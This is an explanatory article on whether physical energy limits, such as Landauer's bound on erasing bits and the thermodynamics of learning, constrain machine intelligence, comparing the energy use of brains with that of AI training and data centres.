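# Thermodynamic and energy-based limits on machine intelligence

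## What does it mean to say that energy limits intelligence?

Brains and computers are physical systems that need energy to work, and they give off almost all of it as heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a stored bit, an elementary step in computing, requires a minimum amount of energy. Present chips use vastly more than that minimum on each step. Physicists, neuroscientists and AI researchers disagree about whether either the theoretical minimum or the energy chips actually use limits what a machine can learn to do, partly because they mean different things by "limit".

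Discussions of this question usually start by comparing the power that brains and machines use. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (2026) gives a figure of about 20 watts for the human brain, roughly what two LED bulbs draw. In November 2026 the largest AI data centre in operation, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, could supply its computing hardware with about 1,037 megawatts, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI. That is enough power for about 52 million brains. The data centre figure is a capacity, not a measured draw, and Epoch AI expects such estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. An error of that size is small compared with the gap between the brain and the data centre.

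People draw different conclusions from the gap. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, conclude that a machine well beyond human intelligence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future on current computer architectures, mainly because it would need too much energy. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, calls it a mistake to assume that a human and a machine need the same energy for the same mental task, so he thinks we can infer little about AI's energy needs from the brain's. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, accept that the brain is far more efficient and look to it for design ideas. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thinks AI has probably already caught up with people in energy efficiency, if one counts only the energy a trained model uses to answer a question.

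### Four claims

These positions are not all answers to one question. At least four claims are in play, and each needs something different to be true.

The boldest claim is that physics prevents machines from exceeding some level of ability. This would be true only if exceeding that level took more energy than any machine could ever have, however well designed. That includes machines that use reversible computation, which erases nothing and so can in principle dissipate as little energy as one likes if it runs slowly enough. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on superintelligence, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list several physical limits that apply to every computer: Landauer's minimum energy for erasing information, Bremermann's limit on the speed of computation, and the Bekenstein bound on how much information fits into a finite space with finite energy. They accept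 that these limits are real but concede that they give no easy way to predict whether a particular feat, such as simulating a full human brain, is possible. They discuss energy supply separately, as a bottleneck that might slow progress and that investment or better efficiency might relieve.

The claim that today's hardware would need more power than exists is easier to defend than the claim that superintelligence is impossible in principle, which Stiefel and Coggan say they do not believe. They estimate that a machine that outdoes a single human brain threefold would need roughly 10¹⁵ watts, about eight hundred times the generating capacity of the United States. This holds if the machine must do as much computing as they suppose, and if chips remain as inefficient relative to the brain as they estimate. The claim could also stop being true as hardware improves. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*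 puts the improvement in the energy efficiency of AI hardware at roughly 40% a year. If that pace lasted, it would close a thousandfold shortfall in about twenty years.

Another argument holds that AI must use as much energy as evolution and childhood did to produce human intelligence. At a summit in India in February 2026, Altman said, "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," and counted twenty years of food and the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*). He was defending AI's electricity use, but the same comparison can support the opposite argument, that if nature had to use that much energy to produce intelligence, perhaps a machine does too. This assumes that intelligence required that much energy, not just that nature happened to use it, and that an AI cannot take over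 the result ready-made, for instance by training on what people have written.

The last claim differs in kind from the others. It is that intelligence is itself a process of dissipating energy, much as a whirlpool exists only while the water runs. *AHaH Computing* (2014), a paper on adaptive electronics, contains a version of this claim, in which living systems keep repairing themselves by constantly dissipating free energy and their ability to adapt is a by-product. Unintelligent systems also use energy, so for the claim to be informative, the flow of energy would have to explain why a system is intelligent, and explain it better than a description of its computations does.

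People easily mistake evidence for one of these claims for evidence of another. For example, the gigawatts at New Carlisle are good evidence about chips in 2026, but we can learn almost nothing from them about the laws of physics.

### Joules, heat and a mug of tea

The joule is the standard unit of energy, and lifting an apple by a metre takes about one. The watt is a unit of power, the rate at which energy flows, and one watt is one joule per second. Electricity bills use the kilowatt-hour, the energy a thousand-watt heater uses in an hour, or 3.6 million joules. A 20-watt brain uses a little under half a kilowatt-hour a day. Comparing 20 watts with a gigawatt therefore shows only how fast the brain and the data centre use energy, not how much they accomplish. The New Carlisle data centre, for example, may be serving millions of people at once.

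A mug of hot tea cooling in a closed kitchen illustrates work, free energy, entropy and dissipation. As the tea cools, its energy passes into the air, but the total energy in the kitchen stays the same. While the tea is hotter than the room, a small engine could use the temperature difference to do work, such as turning a fan. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can become work, and once the tea reaches room temperature, there is none left to extract from the temperature difference. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements fit what an observer knows of a system. There are vastly more ways to share the tea's extra energy among all the molecules in the kitchen than to keep it in the mug, so the cooling raises the total entropy, which on average never falls. Dissipation is the conversion of the tea's energy into heat in the surroundings that can no longer do useful work.

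A data centre does much the same on a larger scale. Electricity comes in with nearly all of its energy available for work, and that energy goes out as warm air and warm water. This is why people often treat the energy a computer consumes and the heat it dissipates as one number, though strictly they differ. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) write that the energy consumed equals the heat dissipated, plus any change in the system's internal energy, plus work done on the outside world, plus energy stored for later. The last three terms are tiny for a data centre over a day, but not for a robot that carries bricks upstairs. The laws that set a minimum energy for computing apply to the heat dissipated.

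### What goes on the bill

Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Training fits a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to data. Inference runs the finished model to answer a request. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an overview for Epoch AI, estimates that recent frontier training runs take around 10²⁶ FLOP and a chatbot's response around 10¹⁴.

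A model is trained once and then used billions of times, so any figure for the energy of an answer depends on whether it includes a share of the training energy. Dividing the training energy among all the later answers is called amortisation. If training takes 310 gigawatt-hours, amortising it over a billion answers adds 310 watt-hours to each, far more than running the model uses. Over a trillion answers it adds 0.31 watt-hours, about as much as a short answer itself uses. Ostrovsky's estimate of 0.6 watt-hours for a reply from a free chatbot includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. Bahi (2026) excludes that energy in deriving 0.34 watt-hours for a short chat answer in *TokWatt*, a database of published estimates.

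The accounting boundary separates the energy use that a comparison counts from the energy use it leaves out, and moving it can change a result more than any improvement in the machine. Bahi discusses an example from Google, which reported two figures for the same population of prompts: 0.24 watt-hours per prompt when it counted the whole serving system, and 0.10 when it counted only the chips doing the work. The lower figure also reflected somewhat more favourable operating conditions. For training, Ostrovsky notes that companies use many times as much computing on experiments and abandoned models as on the final run, so a figure for the final run alone leaves out most of the computing used in development.

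Even in theory, the heat a device must release depends on where its boundary is drawn. Takahashi and Hayashi prove that a device can record any amount of information with arbitrarily little heat if someone outside the boundary has already supplied it with blank memory. The heat is instead released outside the boundary, when the memory is blanked.

### A ladder of energies

The amounts of energy in these arguments span more than forty orders of magnitude (factors of ten), from erasing a bit to the whole world's energy consumption, so it helps to list them together in one unit.

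The Landauer limit is the least heat released on average when one bit is erased. It equals kT ln 2, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The energy used per chip operation can be estimated by dividing the energy of a large training run by the number of arithmetic operations it performed. Epoch AI estimates that the final training of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 310 gigawatt-hours, and a copy of Epoch AI's data in *Power & grid demand* lists the run at 10²⁶·⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP). The energy figure covers the whole facility, including cooling, so the chips' own share is smaller. Both figures rest on vague public statements by xAI. Frontier runs have been growing, so a run in late 2026 has probably used more energy.

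For the top of the ladder, Bahi cites the International Energy Agency's estimate that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity. This puts the world's electricity use at about 10²⁰ joules a year. Electricity is only part of the energy that people use. The physicist Lawrence Krauss, whom Sandberg quotes, wrote in 2015 that 10 terawatts was within a factor of two of humanity's total power consumption. Ten terawatts for a year is about 3 × 10²⁰ joules.

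| Step | Energy in joules | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit | 3 × 10⁻²¹ | Landauer limit at room temperature |
| One chip operation (FLOP) | 2 × 10⁻¹² | Grok 4 training, whole facility |
| One short chat answer | 1.2 × 10³ | 0.34 watt-hours, from Bahi |
| One brain-day | 1.7 × 10⁶ | 20 watts for 24 hours |
| One childhood, brain only | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | 20 watts for 20 years |
| One frontier training run | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 310 gigawatt-hours, from Epoch AI |
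| A year of world electricity | 1 × 10²⁰ | Bahi, from the 2024 data-centre share |
| A year of world energy, all forms | a few × 10²⁰ | Krauss's 2015 figure, in Sandberg |

The Landauer limit is a physical minimum and will be the same in a century, while the chip and training entries describe engineering at one moment. The childhood entry depends on how much of the body's energy is counted. A diet of 2,000 kilocalories a day supplies the whole body with about 97 watts, and counting all of it makes the entry nearly five times as large.

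The energy used for an answer depends on the request. A short chat answer uses as much energy as a brain does in one minute. Bahi gives 4.7 watt-hours for an answer with extended reasoning, enough to run a brain for 14 minutes, and about 150 watt-hours for a task handed to a coding agent, enough for seven and a half hours. The agent figure is weakly supported because it comes from one analyst's usage logs and assumptions about energy use.

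### From energy to ability

None of these numbers mentions intelligence. To get from a limit on energy to a limit on ability one needs a further premise, about how much energy a given ability takes. Write N for the number of operations that the ability requires, c for the energy cost of each, and E for the energy available. Energy rules the ability out only if

N × c > E.

Physics bears on the smallest possible c, engineers can measure the present c, and energy statistics give E. At Grok 4's energy per operation, a year of the world's electricity would power about 5 × 10³¹ FLOP, or some 90,000 training runs the size of Grok 4's. The ladder doesn't show what abilities would result, because N has to come from a theory of intelligence or from experience with actual systems.

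Stiefel and Coggan openly assume that a machine can equal human intelligence only by carrying out computations of the same magnitude of complexity per unit of time, and they rule out shortcuts through clever programming. They compare this to pulling a cart a given distance, which takes the same work whether an ox or a car does it. The comparison helps their case less than it seems to, because on a level road nearly all of that work goes into friction, which better wheels reduce.

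Sandberg's counterexample is sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds. The brain uses 72,000 joules in an hour, while a hundred-watt processor running for ten microseconds uses a thousandth of a joule. Sorting suits computers unusually well, so this ratio should not be generalized to all thinking, but it does show that the energy a task requires depends on how the system does it. N also changes over time for the kind of AI that companies build. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition network of 2012, has since fallen about threefold a year. There is presumably a lower limit, but nobody knows what it is for general intelligence.

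The brain produces human thought on 20 watts, so no law of physics can require more power than that for human-level ability. We have no example of abilities beyond the human to measure, so any figure for N for those abilities is a conjecture.

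## How little energy could computing and learning take?

Landauer's argument gives a minimum for c, the energy used by one operation, when the operation erases information. Computing without erasing has no known minimum energy, though it requires more of other resources. Physicists have more recently extended the argument from erasing to learning.

### Erasing one bit

*The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (Condon, Doty and colleagues, 2026) illustrates erasing a bit with a cylinder that contains a single gas particle and stands in a room at temperature T. The cylinder stores a 1 if the particle is in the top half and a 0 if it is in the bottom half. Erasing the bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before. A piston can do this by pushing down until the particle is confined to the bottom half.

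A one-particle gas in a volume V pushes on the piston with an average pressure of kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Adding up the work of a slow push from the full volume to half of it gives

W = kT ln(V ÷ ½V) = kT ln 2.

The particle's energy depends only on its temperature, which the room keeps constant, so all of this work ends up in the room as heat. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, kT is 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joules and ln 2 is 0.693, so the Landauer limit is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At that limit, one joule would erase 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

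The result does not depend on the piston. Erasure turns two equally likely states into one, which lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, and at temperature T that takes kT ln 2 of heat. For any memory,

heat released ≥ kT ln 2 × (H before − H after),

where H is the Shannon entropy, the uncertainty about the memory's contents in bits. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an H of 1. One that is 0 nine times out of ten has an H of 0.47, so erasing it needs less than half as much heat, and a bit already known to be 0 costs nothing to "erase".

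The work that produces this heat can be recovered if the bit was random and the piston moves slowly enough. Letting the piston move back returns all the work, though it makes the bit random again. Erasing data that are not random wastes the work irretrievably, because the surroundings gain entropy and the memory loses none. Bennett (2003), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, points out that this is the usual case in a computer, where the program and its input determine every bit.

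The philosophers John Earman and John Norton have objected that Landauer's principle is not independent of the second law. Bennett largely agrees, but defends the principle as a way to see where energy must be dissipated. If anything, the objection supports the limit on machines, because it makes that limit as secure as the second law.

### Weighing the heat of a bit

Nobody tested the prediction directly for half a century. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, describe a one-bit memory made from a single microscopic particle that could sit in either of two neighbouring traps. As they erased the bit more slowly, the average heat released fell to the Landauer limit.

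Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, had finer control. They used a fluorescent bead 200 nanometres across, floating in water. Every 10 milliseconds a camera located the bead and a computer set voltages that pushed it as if it sat in a landscape with two valleys, 5 micrometres apart. To erase the bit, they lowered the ridge between the valleys, tilted the landscape to the right, raised the ridge again and removed the tilt, so the bead always finished in the right-hand valley. In a control experiment without the tilt, the bead finished in either valley at random, so the procedure erased nothing.

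Slower cycles took less work. Extrapolating to infinitely slow cycles gives an average of 0.71 ± 0.03 kT for erasure, where the theoretical limit is 0.693 kT, and 0.05 ± 0.03 kT for the control, where theory predicts zero. The control result rules out that the erasure work went into moving the bead around. Some individual erasures took less work than the limit, which is possible because the limit applies only to the average. The same fit gives 2.1 kT, three times the limit, for an erasure lasting 15 seconds, which is about how long the bead needs to drift from one valley to the other.

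A faster memory can be erased in less time, but it has the same trade-off between speed and energy. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, stored a bit in the position of a tiny lever that vibrates about a thousand times a second. For slow erasures, the work required above Landauer's limit was inversely proportional to the time taken. When they erased the bit within a couple of vibrations, the lever warmed up because it couldn't shed heat fast enough, and the simplest procedure left it in the wrong state more than 10% of the time. A procedure found by machine learning failed only 0.1% to 1% of the time and required much less work.

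In *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath*, Dago and Bellon (2026) erased a similar memory using 0.54 kT, or 78% of the Landauer limit. The circuit that created the two valleys switched between them slightly late, which required it to store which valley the lever had come from. Counting only the lever leaves out this stored information. Dago and Bellon conclude that the circuit's memory explains the saving and that the limit still stands.

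### Computing without erasing

Ordinary logic discards information. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. In 1973 Bennett showed how to avoid this. His machine runs a program while recording what it would need to undo each step. It copies the answer into blank memory, then runs the program backwards, which clears the record and leaves only the input and the answer. Two possible states never merge into one, so Landauer's argument sets no minimum for the heat the machine gives off.

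One drawback of a machine that dissipates no energy is that it runs slowly, because nothing pushes it forwards. Thermal jostling moves it back and forth along its sequence of steps, so a program of t steps takes around t² moves to finish, or about 10¹⁸ for a program of a billion steps. Even then, the chance of finding the machine at the answer is only about 1 in t. Bennett's remedy was to dissipate a small amount of energy at each step, far below kT ln 2, to keep the machine drifting forwards. Faster drift requires more energy per step.

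A reversible machine also needs memory to record its steps, and this record grows with the number of steps even if the program itself needs very little memory. Later schemes keep a shorter record and recompute what is missing, which takes longer. According to Condon and colleagues, it is still unknown whether a reversible machine can always match an ordinary one in both time and memory.

A machine that solves one problem after another must also eventually overwrite its old inputs. *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?* (Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues, 2023) counts this as an unavoidable use of energy in the full cycle. Errors are harder to account for. Most models of reversible computers assume hardware that never makes a mistake, but real hardware does, and correcting a mistake erases information because it maps the wrong state and the right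 one onto the same state. Bennett wrote in the early 2000s that the thermodynamics of error correction in such machines appeared "to be in its infancy".

Anyone arguing that physics limits what machines can do would have to show that some ability requires erasing some minimum number of bits, or requires a speed or reliability that no reversible machine could reach with the energy available.

### From erasing to learning

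Learning looks like a promising place to find such a requirement, because a learner takes in a lot of data and keeps only a little. D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression*, worked out the minimum for about the simplest case there is, fitting a straight line through the origin to n data points. The machine reads n pairs of numbers, keeps one number (the slope) and clears the rest to make room for new data. The minimum heat is

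kT ln 2 × (n × H of one pair − H of the slope).

Suppose there are a thousand pairs, each with 40 bits of entropy. The machine erases 40,000 bits and keeps perhaps 30, so nearly all of the energy goes into discarding the data rather than storing what the machine learned. This also holds for stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train AI models, which adjusts the parameters slightly after each small batch of data. D'Ambrosia and colleagues assume that the machine discards its data irreversibly, but acknowledge that reversible versions of both methods exist.

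Does it matter whether the stored information is useful? Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, showed that it does. They considered any small system, such as a molecule in a cell, that responds to a changing signal while in contact with surroundings at a fixed temperature. The system's state carries some information about the present value of the signal, which they call its memory, and some about the next value, its predictive power. Each time the signal changes, the average energy dissipated is

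kT ln 2 × (memory − predictive power),

with both in bits. They call the difference "nostalgia". It is information about the past that does not help with the future.

A system that always records the present value of a signal that is either high or low has one bit of memory. If the signal is a series of fair coin tosses, the record doesn't help predict the next toss, and the system dissipates at least the full Landauer limit at every toss. If the signal keeps its value nine times out of ten, the record provides 0.53 bits of information about the next value, and the minimum falls to 0.47 of the limit. So among systems with the same amount of memory, better predictors can dissipate less. A system that remembers nothing also has no nostalgia (stored information that doesn't help predict the signal), so the result doesn't imply that saving energy always favours a better model of the world. The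 result also assumes that the system does not influence the signal, so it doesn't apply to most of what an animal or a robot does.

Sebastian Goldt and Udo Seifert found a thermodynamic limit on learning. They modelled a single artificial neuron that learns to answer yes or no to patterns of inputs. They treated each of its adjustable weights as a physical object that thermal noise shakes while the training examples push it. In Goldt and Seifert (2016), *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Learning*, the neuron memorised randomly chosen answers, and the total information it gained about them could never exceed the entropy its weights produced. That entropy is the heat the weights released divided by the temperature, plus any rise in their own entropy. Hebbian learning, a classic learning rule, fell short of this limit even when learning was infinitely slow.

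Memorising is a poor test of learning, so Goldt and Seifert (2017), in *Thermodynamic efficiency of learning a rule in neural networks*, gave the neuron examples of a rule and asked how well it handled inputs that it had not seen. They proved that

information about the correct answer to a new input ≤ entropy produced by each weight.

A neuron that is wrong 5% of the time has 0.71 bits of information about each answer. Each of its weights must therefore have produced at least 0.71 × k ln 2 of entropy, which corresponds to 2 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Even a perfect neuron has only one bit of information about a yes-or-no answer, so this bound never exceeds k ln 2 per weight, however hard the rule was to find. The proof covers many learning algorithms, but only for this simple network.

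### Structure per joule

Knowing a lot about the data is not the same as understanding what produced them. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore introduce a hidden variable Z that determines how the learner's environment behaves. Z might be the rules of a game, and the data X might be records of matches. They count the bits about Z that the learner's state contains after training and did not contain before, ΔI. The learner meets Z only through X, so it cannot gain more information about Z than about X. Combining this with a version of Goldt and Seifert's inequality gives

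ΔI ≤ (ΔS + Q/T) ÷ (k ln 2),

where Q is the heat released and ΔS is the change in the learner's own entropy. If the learner's entropy ends each round of learning where it started, ΔS is zero and

ΔI ≤ Q ÷ (kT ln 2).

At 300 kelvin, then, a learner can acquire at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits of structure per joule of heat, the same number as for erasing bits. Takahashi and Hayashi build an efficiency measure on this bound, which depends on several assumptions:

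- The learner stays at one temperature, and its physical changes obey the standard relation between the heat a change releases and the odds of that change running in reverse.
- The learner and the data never change at the same instant.
- Z affects the learner only through the data.
- The learner reuses a limited memory, and its entropy returns on average to the same value after each round.
- Stored bits must withstand thermal noise to a stated standard of reliability.
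- The energy account includes the cost of preparing any blank memory.

Their Proposition 1 shows what happens if we don't count the energy needed to prepare blank memory. Suppose Z is a string of n bits, and the learner receives a register of n zeros that someone else prepared. The learner goes through Z one bit at a time and flips the matching bit of the register wherever Z has a 1. If Z is 101, the register goes from 000 to 101. The register is now a copy of Z, so the learner has gained all the information in Z, which can be up to n bits.

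Repeating the same flips would turn the register back into zeros, so the operation is reversible. No two states merge, so by Landauer's argument, no heat has to be released. If the learner works slowly enough, the heat released inside the boundary can be arbitrarily small for any n.

This is consistent with the general inequality. The register began with no entropy and ended with as much as Z has, so ΔS alone is large enough to account for the gain, and Q can be zero. But the register is no longer blank. To learn about a new environment, the learner needs n fresh zeros, and making them from random bits takes n × kT ln 2 of energy, wherever they are made. The learner could clear the register without using energy by comparing it with Z and undoing the copy, but it would then lose what it learned.

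### A trillion parameters

A large AI model with 10¹² parameters of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Writing them into blank memory need not use any energy, so the minimum is the energy needed to blank the memory, which is about 5 × 10⁻⁸ joules if its old contents were random. Training changes the parameters many times. If it overwrote every parameter a million times and erased all 16 bits each time, the minimum would be about 0.05 joules, enough to lift an apple five centimetres.

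| What the machine erases | Bits | Minimum heat at 300 kelvin |
|---|---|---|
| Old contents of the memory, once | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ joules |
| All the parameters, a million times | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 0.05 joules |
| 16 bits at every operation of Grok 4's final training run | 8 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10⁷ joules |

Grok 4's final training run, at about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ joules, used more than 10¹⁶ times the minimum for a million overwrites.

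Even the figure for a million overwrites is too high to be a strict minimum. A training step changes each parameter only slightly, and a machine that kept the batch of data could in principle calculate the change and undo it. In D'Ambrosia and colleagues' calculation, the parameter's entropy after one step cancels its entropy before the next, so the minimum includes only the energy needed to discard the data.

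Comparing a whole training run with the energy needed to write its result is a little unfair, because training involves an enormous amount of arithmetic and ordinary chips discard intermediate results all the time. The last row of the table includes this erasure, assuming 16 bits erased in each of the run's roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which raises the minimum to about 6 kilowatt-hours. A real arithmetic circuit probably erases many more bits per operation, but even a minimum a thousand times higher would be only about a fifty-thousandth of the energy the run used.

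### Why fast computers pay more

Wolpert and colleagues call Landauer's bound "almost useless for analyzing real-world computers". The bound applies to an ideal process that has unlimited time and can use any physical means. Real computers work under constraints, nearly all of which add heat beyond Landauer's minimum.

One constraint is speed. A memory changes state through many small random jumps, some of them in the wrong direction. Wolpert and colleagues cite a theorem that erasing a random bit produces at least k ÷ 2A of entropy beyond the Landauer limit, where A is the average number of jumps. This extra entropy is at least 0.01k if there is time for fifty jumps, but at least 0.5k if there is time for only one, which adds over 70% to the Landauer limit.

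Going slowly doesn't always reduce the heat in practice. *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory*, a 2024 paper on the memory cells used in computers, cites measurements on real cells in which the heat grew in proportion to the time taken, probably because current leaks through a circuit for as long as it is powered.

Reliable operation can require far more energy than the Landauer limit. If the random fluctuations of a steady current through a device must stay within 1% of its average, a theorem about steady states implies that the device must produce at least 20,000k of entropy over the period in question. At room temperature, this means dissipating at least 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, nearly 30,000 times the Landauer limit.

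Computers also run on a clock and repeat the same physical process at every tick, whatever data they contain. An eraser designed for random bits releases the full kT ln 2 of heat per bit even when 90% of the bits are 0, although the minimum for such bits is only 0.47 of that. Each part of a computer also can't take account of everything stored in the others. If two cells contain copies of the same random bit, they hold only one bit of uncertainty between them, but circuits that erase them separately release at least 2kT ln 2, twice the minimum for erasing them together.

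Parallel computing, which makes AI chips fast, can increase the energy a computation wastes. Condon and colleagues studied circuits that check whether n random bits are all 1. A circuit that combines the bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, finishes in about log n rounds, but it must waste energy in proportion to n. A circuit that goes through the bits one at a time needs about n rounds, but it can keep its waste below a fixed amount however large n is.

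These theorems don't explain all the heat that present chips give off. Ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins in cells, carry out simple decoding within a factor of ten of Landauer's limit. Wolpert and colleagues leave open whether there is a fundamental reason for the gap in energy efficiency between computers and nature's best devices.

These results concern the energy needed to handle bits quickly and reliably. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) similarly argues that entropy production limits how efficiently a learner can change in a given time, but not which states it can eventually reach. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy per bit, but it doesn't determine how many bits an ability takes. A trillion parameters filled with random numbers have the same minimum energy, 5 × 10⁻⁸ joules, as the trillion parameters of a model that can prove theorems.

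## How close is the brain to the physical minimum?

Present AI hardware uses far more energy than the physical minimum for the bits it erases. For the brain, published estimates of this gap range from a factor of 1.26 to about a hundred billion. People broadly agree on how much energy the brain uses, but disagree about how much computing it does with that energy and which minimum to compare it with.

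### Where the 20 watts go

The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight and uses about 20% of the body's energy. Its cells get their energy by breaking down ATP, a molecule they make using glucose and oxygen. A neuron uses much of its ATP to pump ions (charged atoms) across its membrane and so maintain a voltage. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse that runs down a long fibre called the axon. The axon ends in synapses, junctions where the spike can release chemicals that let ions flow into the next neuron. That neuron then has to pump the ions back out.

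Estimates differ on how the brain uses its energy. Sandberg cites a 2003 estimate that 28% goes to maintaining resting voltages in neurons and 10% to maintaining them in glia, the cells that support neurons, while spikes take 13% and chemical signalling about 1%. *The restless brain* (2015) attributes 60% to 80% to signalling triggered by spikes, though with a caution about the basis for that figure. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) attributes at least half to maintaining membrane voltages. The categories overlap because the pumps that maintain the resting voltage also restore it after each signal.

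*Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) compares the cortex's energy use with its number of synapses and concludes that synapses use most of that energy, often 90% or more. A synapse in the primate cortex uses 160,000 to 280,000 ATP molecules a second.

Computation in the narrow sense may use very little of this energy. Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, separated the energy a neuron uses to combine its inputs from the energy it uses to send the result elsewhere. They estimated that computation in the cortex takes about 0.2 watts and long-distance communication more than 20 times as much. The version they published the next year gives 0.1 watts and 35 times. Communication can also take more energy than computation in chips. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication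 costs* (2026) cites an estimate that fetching two numbers from memory can take 64,000 times as much energy as adding them.

Thinking hard barely changes the brain's energy use. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies that tracked the brain's glucose consumption and blood flow. According to Quanta Magazine, the review found that the brain uses only about 5% more energy during demanding tasks than at rest. Louis Sokoloff and Seymour Kety noticed more than fifty years ago that tasks hardly affect the brain's consumption. *A Hitchhiker’s Guide to Physical and Cognitive Effort* (2026) still describes the evidence linking mental effort to glucose use as mixed.

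Concentrating raises the brain's 20-watt power use by about five per cent, or one watt, so an hour of it adds about 3,600 joules to the 72,000 that the brain would have used anyway. The smaller figure measures only what a mental task adds. Whether to use it or the total depends on whether the baseline is counted as part of the task, since the brain couldn't do the task without it.

The brain seems to use energy efficiently, given the parts it has. Neurons fire about four times a second on average, although they could carry the most information at around 250. The neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey told Quanta Magazine that this is because evolution maximised the information sent per ATP molecule, not per second. By that measure, the best rate is below ten spikes a second.

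### One bit per spike, or a million per synapse

At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the Landauer limit is 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased. Sandberg used 1.3 × 10⁻²¹, which is less than half the correct value, so the figures below differ somewhat from his. With the correct value, 20 watts could erase at most 6.7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

To estimate how many bits the brain loses, Sandberg used a result from Michael Monteforte and Fred Wolf, who studied a network of simple model neurons. The network is chaotic, so an observer who knows its state only to a fixed precision loses roughly one bit of information about it per neuron per spike. For 10¹¹ neurons that each fire once a second, that is 10¹¹ bits a second, and erasing them would take only 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts. The brain uses 7 × 10¹⁰ times that. Sandberg calls this bound very weak. Losing information about a chaotic system is also not obviously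 the same as erasing a stored bit.

The gap nearly disappears if each synapse does detailed work. With about 8,000 synapses per neuron, each synapse's share of the 20 watts would cover at most 8.4 million erasures a second. The ATP measurements from primate cortex give a similar figure of 6 to 10 million, at about 25 kT per molecule.

Sandberg estimated how much computing a synapse does using the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, a detailed model of how ion currents produce a spike. Simulating one small part of a neuron with them takes about 1.2 million FLOP a second. If a synapse does the equivalent, and each operation erases one bit, the brain uses only 7 times the minimum energy (16.6 times with Sandberg's value for the limit). But if each operation erased eight bits, the factor of 7 would fall below 1, and the brain would be using less than the minimum. That is a good reason to think the count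 describes a digital simulation of a synapse rather than what the synapse itself does. The estimate also depends on the neuron model. Eugene Izhikevich's simpler one needs 13 FLOP where Hodgkin-Huxley needs 1,200, which would put the brain at about 650 times the minimum.

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) reports the smallest gap. It assumes up to 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, each erasing 128 bits, which gives a minimum of 2.37 watts. It allots about 3 watts to computing and communication, or 1.26 times that minimum. The 128 bits are the size of two double-precision numbers, a format that computers use. With one bit per operation, the ratio would be about 160.

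| What the brain is assumed to erase | Bits per second | Minimum power | 20 watts ÷ minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit per spike | 10¹¹ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| One bit per signal arriving at a synapse | 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ watts | 7 × 10⁶ |
| One bit per FLOP, simple model at every synapse | 10¹⁹ | 0.03 watts | 650 |
| One bit per FLOP, detailed model at every synapse | 10²¹ | 3 watts | 7 |
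| 128 bits per operation, 2025 estimate | 8 × 10²⁰ | 2.4 watts | 8 |

As Sandberg writes, assuming a number of operations and then calculating an energy "will give you any answer you want".

### A cap on the computing a machine would need

If physics limits how much computing a brain can do on 20 watts, it may also limit how much computing a machine would need to match the brain. Joseph Carlsmith studied this question for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and summarised the study in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020).

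An ordinary FLOP on two 8-bit numbers erases at least 8 bits, because two numbers go in and only one comes out. If the brain erased 8 bits per operation, it could do at most about 10²¹ such operations a second. Real digital multipliers also erase bits in their intermediate steps, about 512 for an efficient 8-bit design. If the brain erased that many, the maximum would fall to 10¹⁹.

However, the brain may not work that way. Finding the two prime factors of a number requires no erasure in principle, because the number and its factors determine each other, yet it can take an enormous number of FLOP. A brain that erased few bits could therefore still do work that a computer would need many FLOP to reproduce. Carlsmith compares this to using the amount of mortar in an old bridge to estimate how many bricks a new one needs, which can work only if the old bridge is made of bricks.

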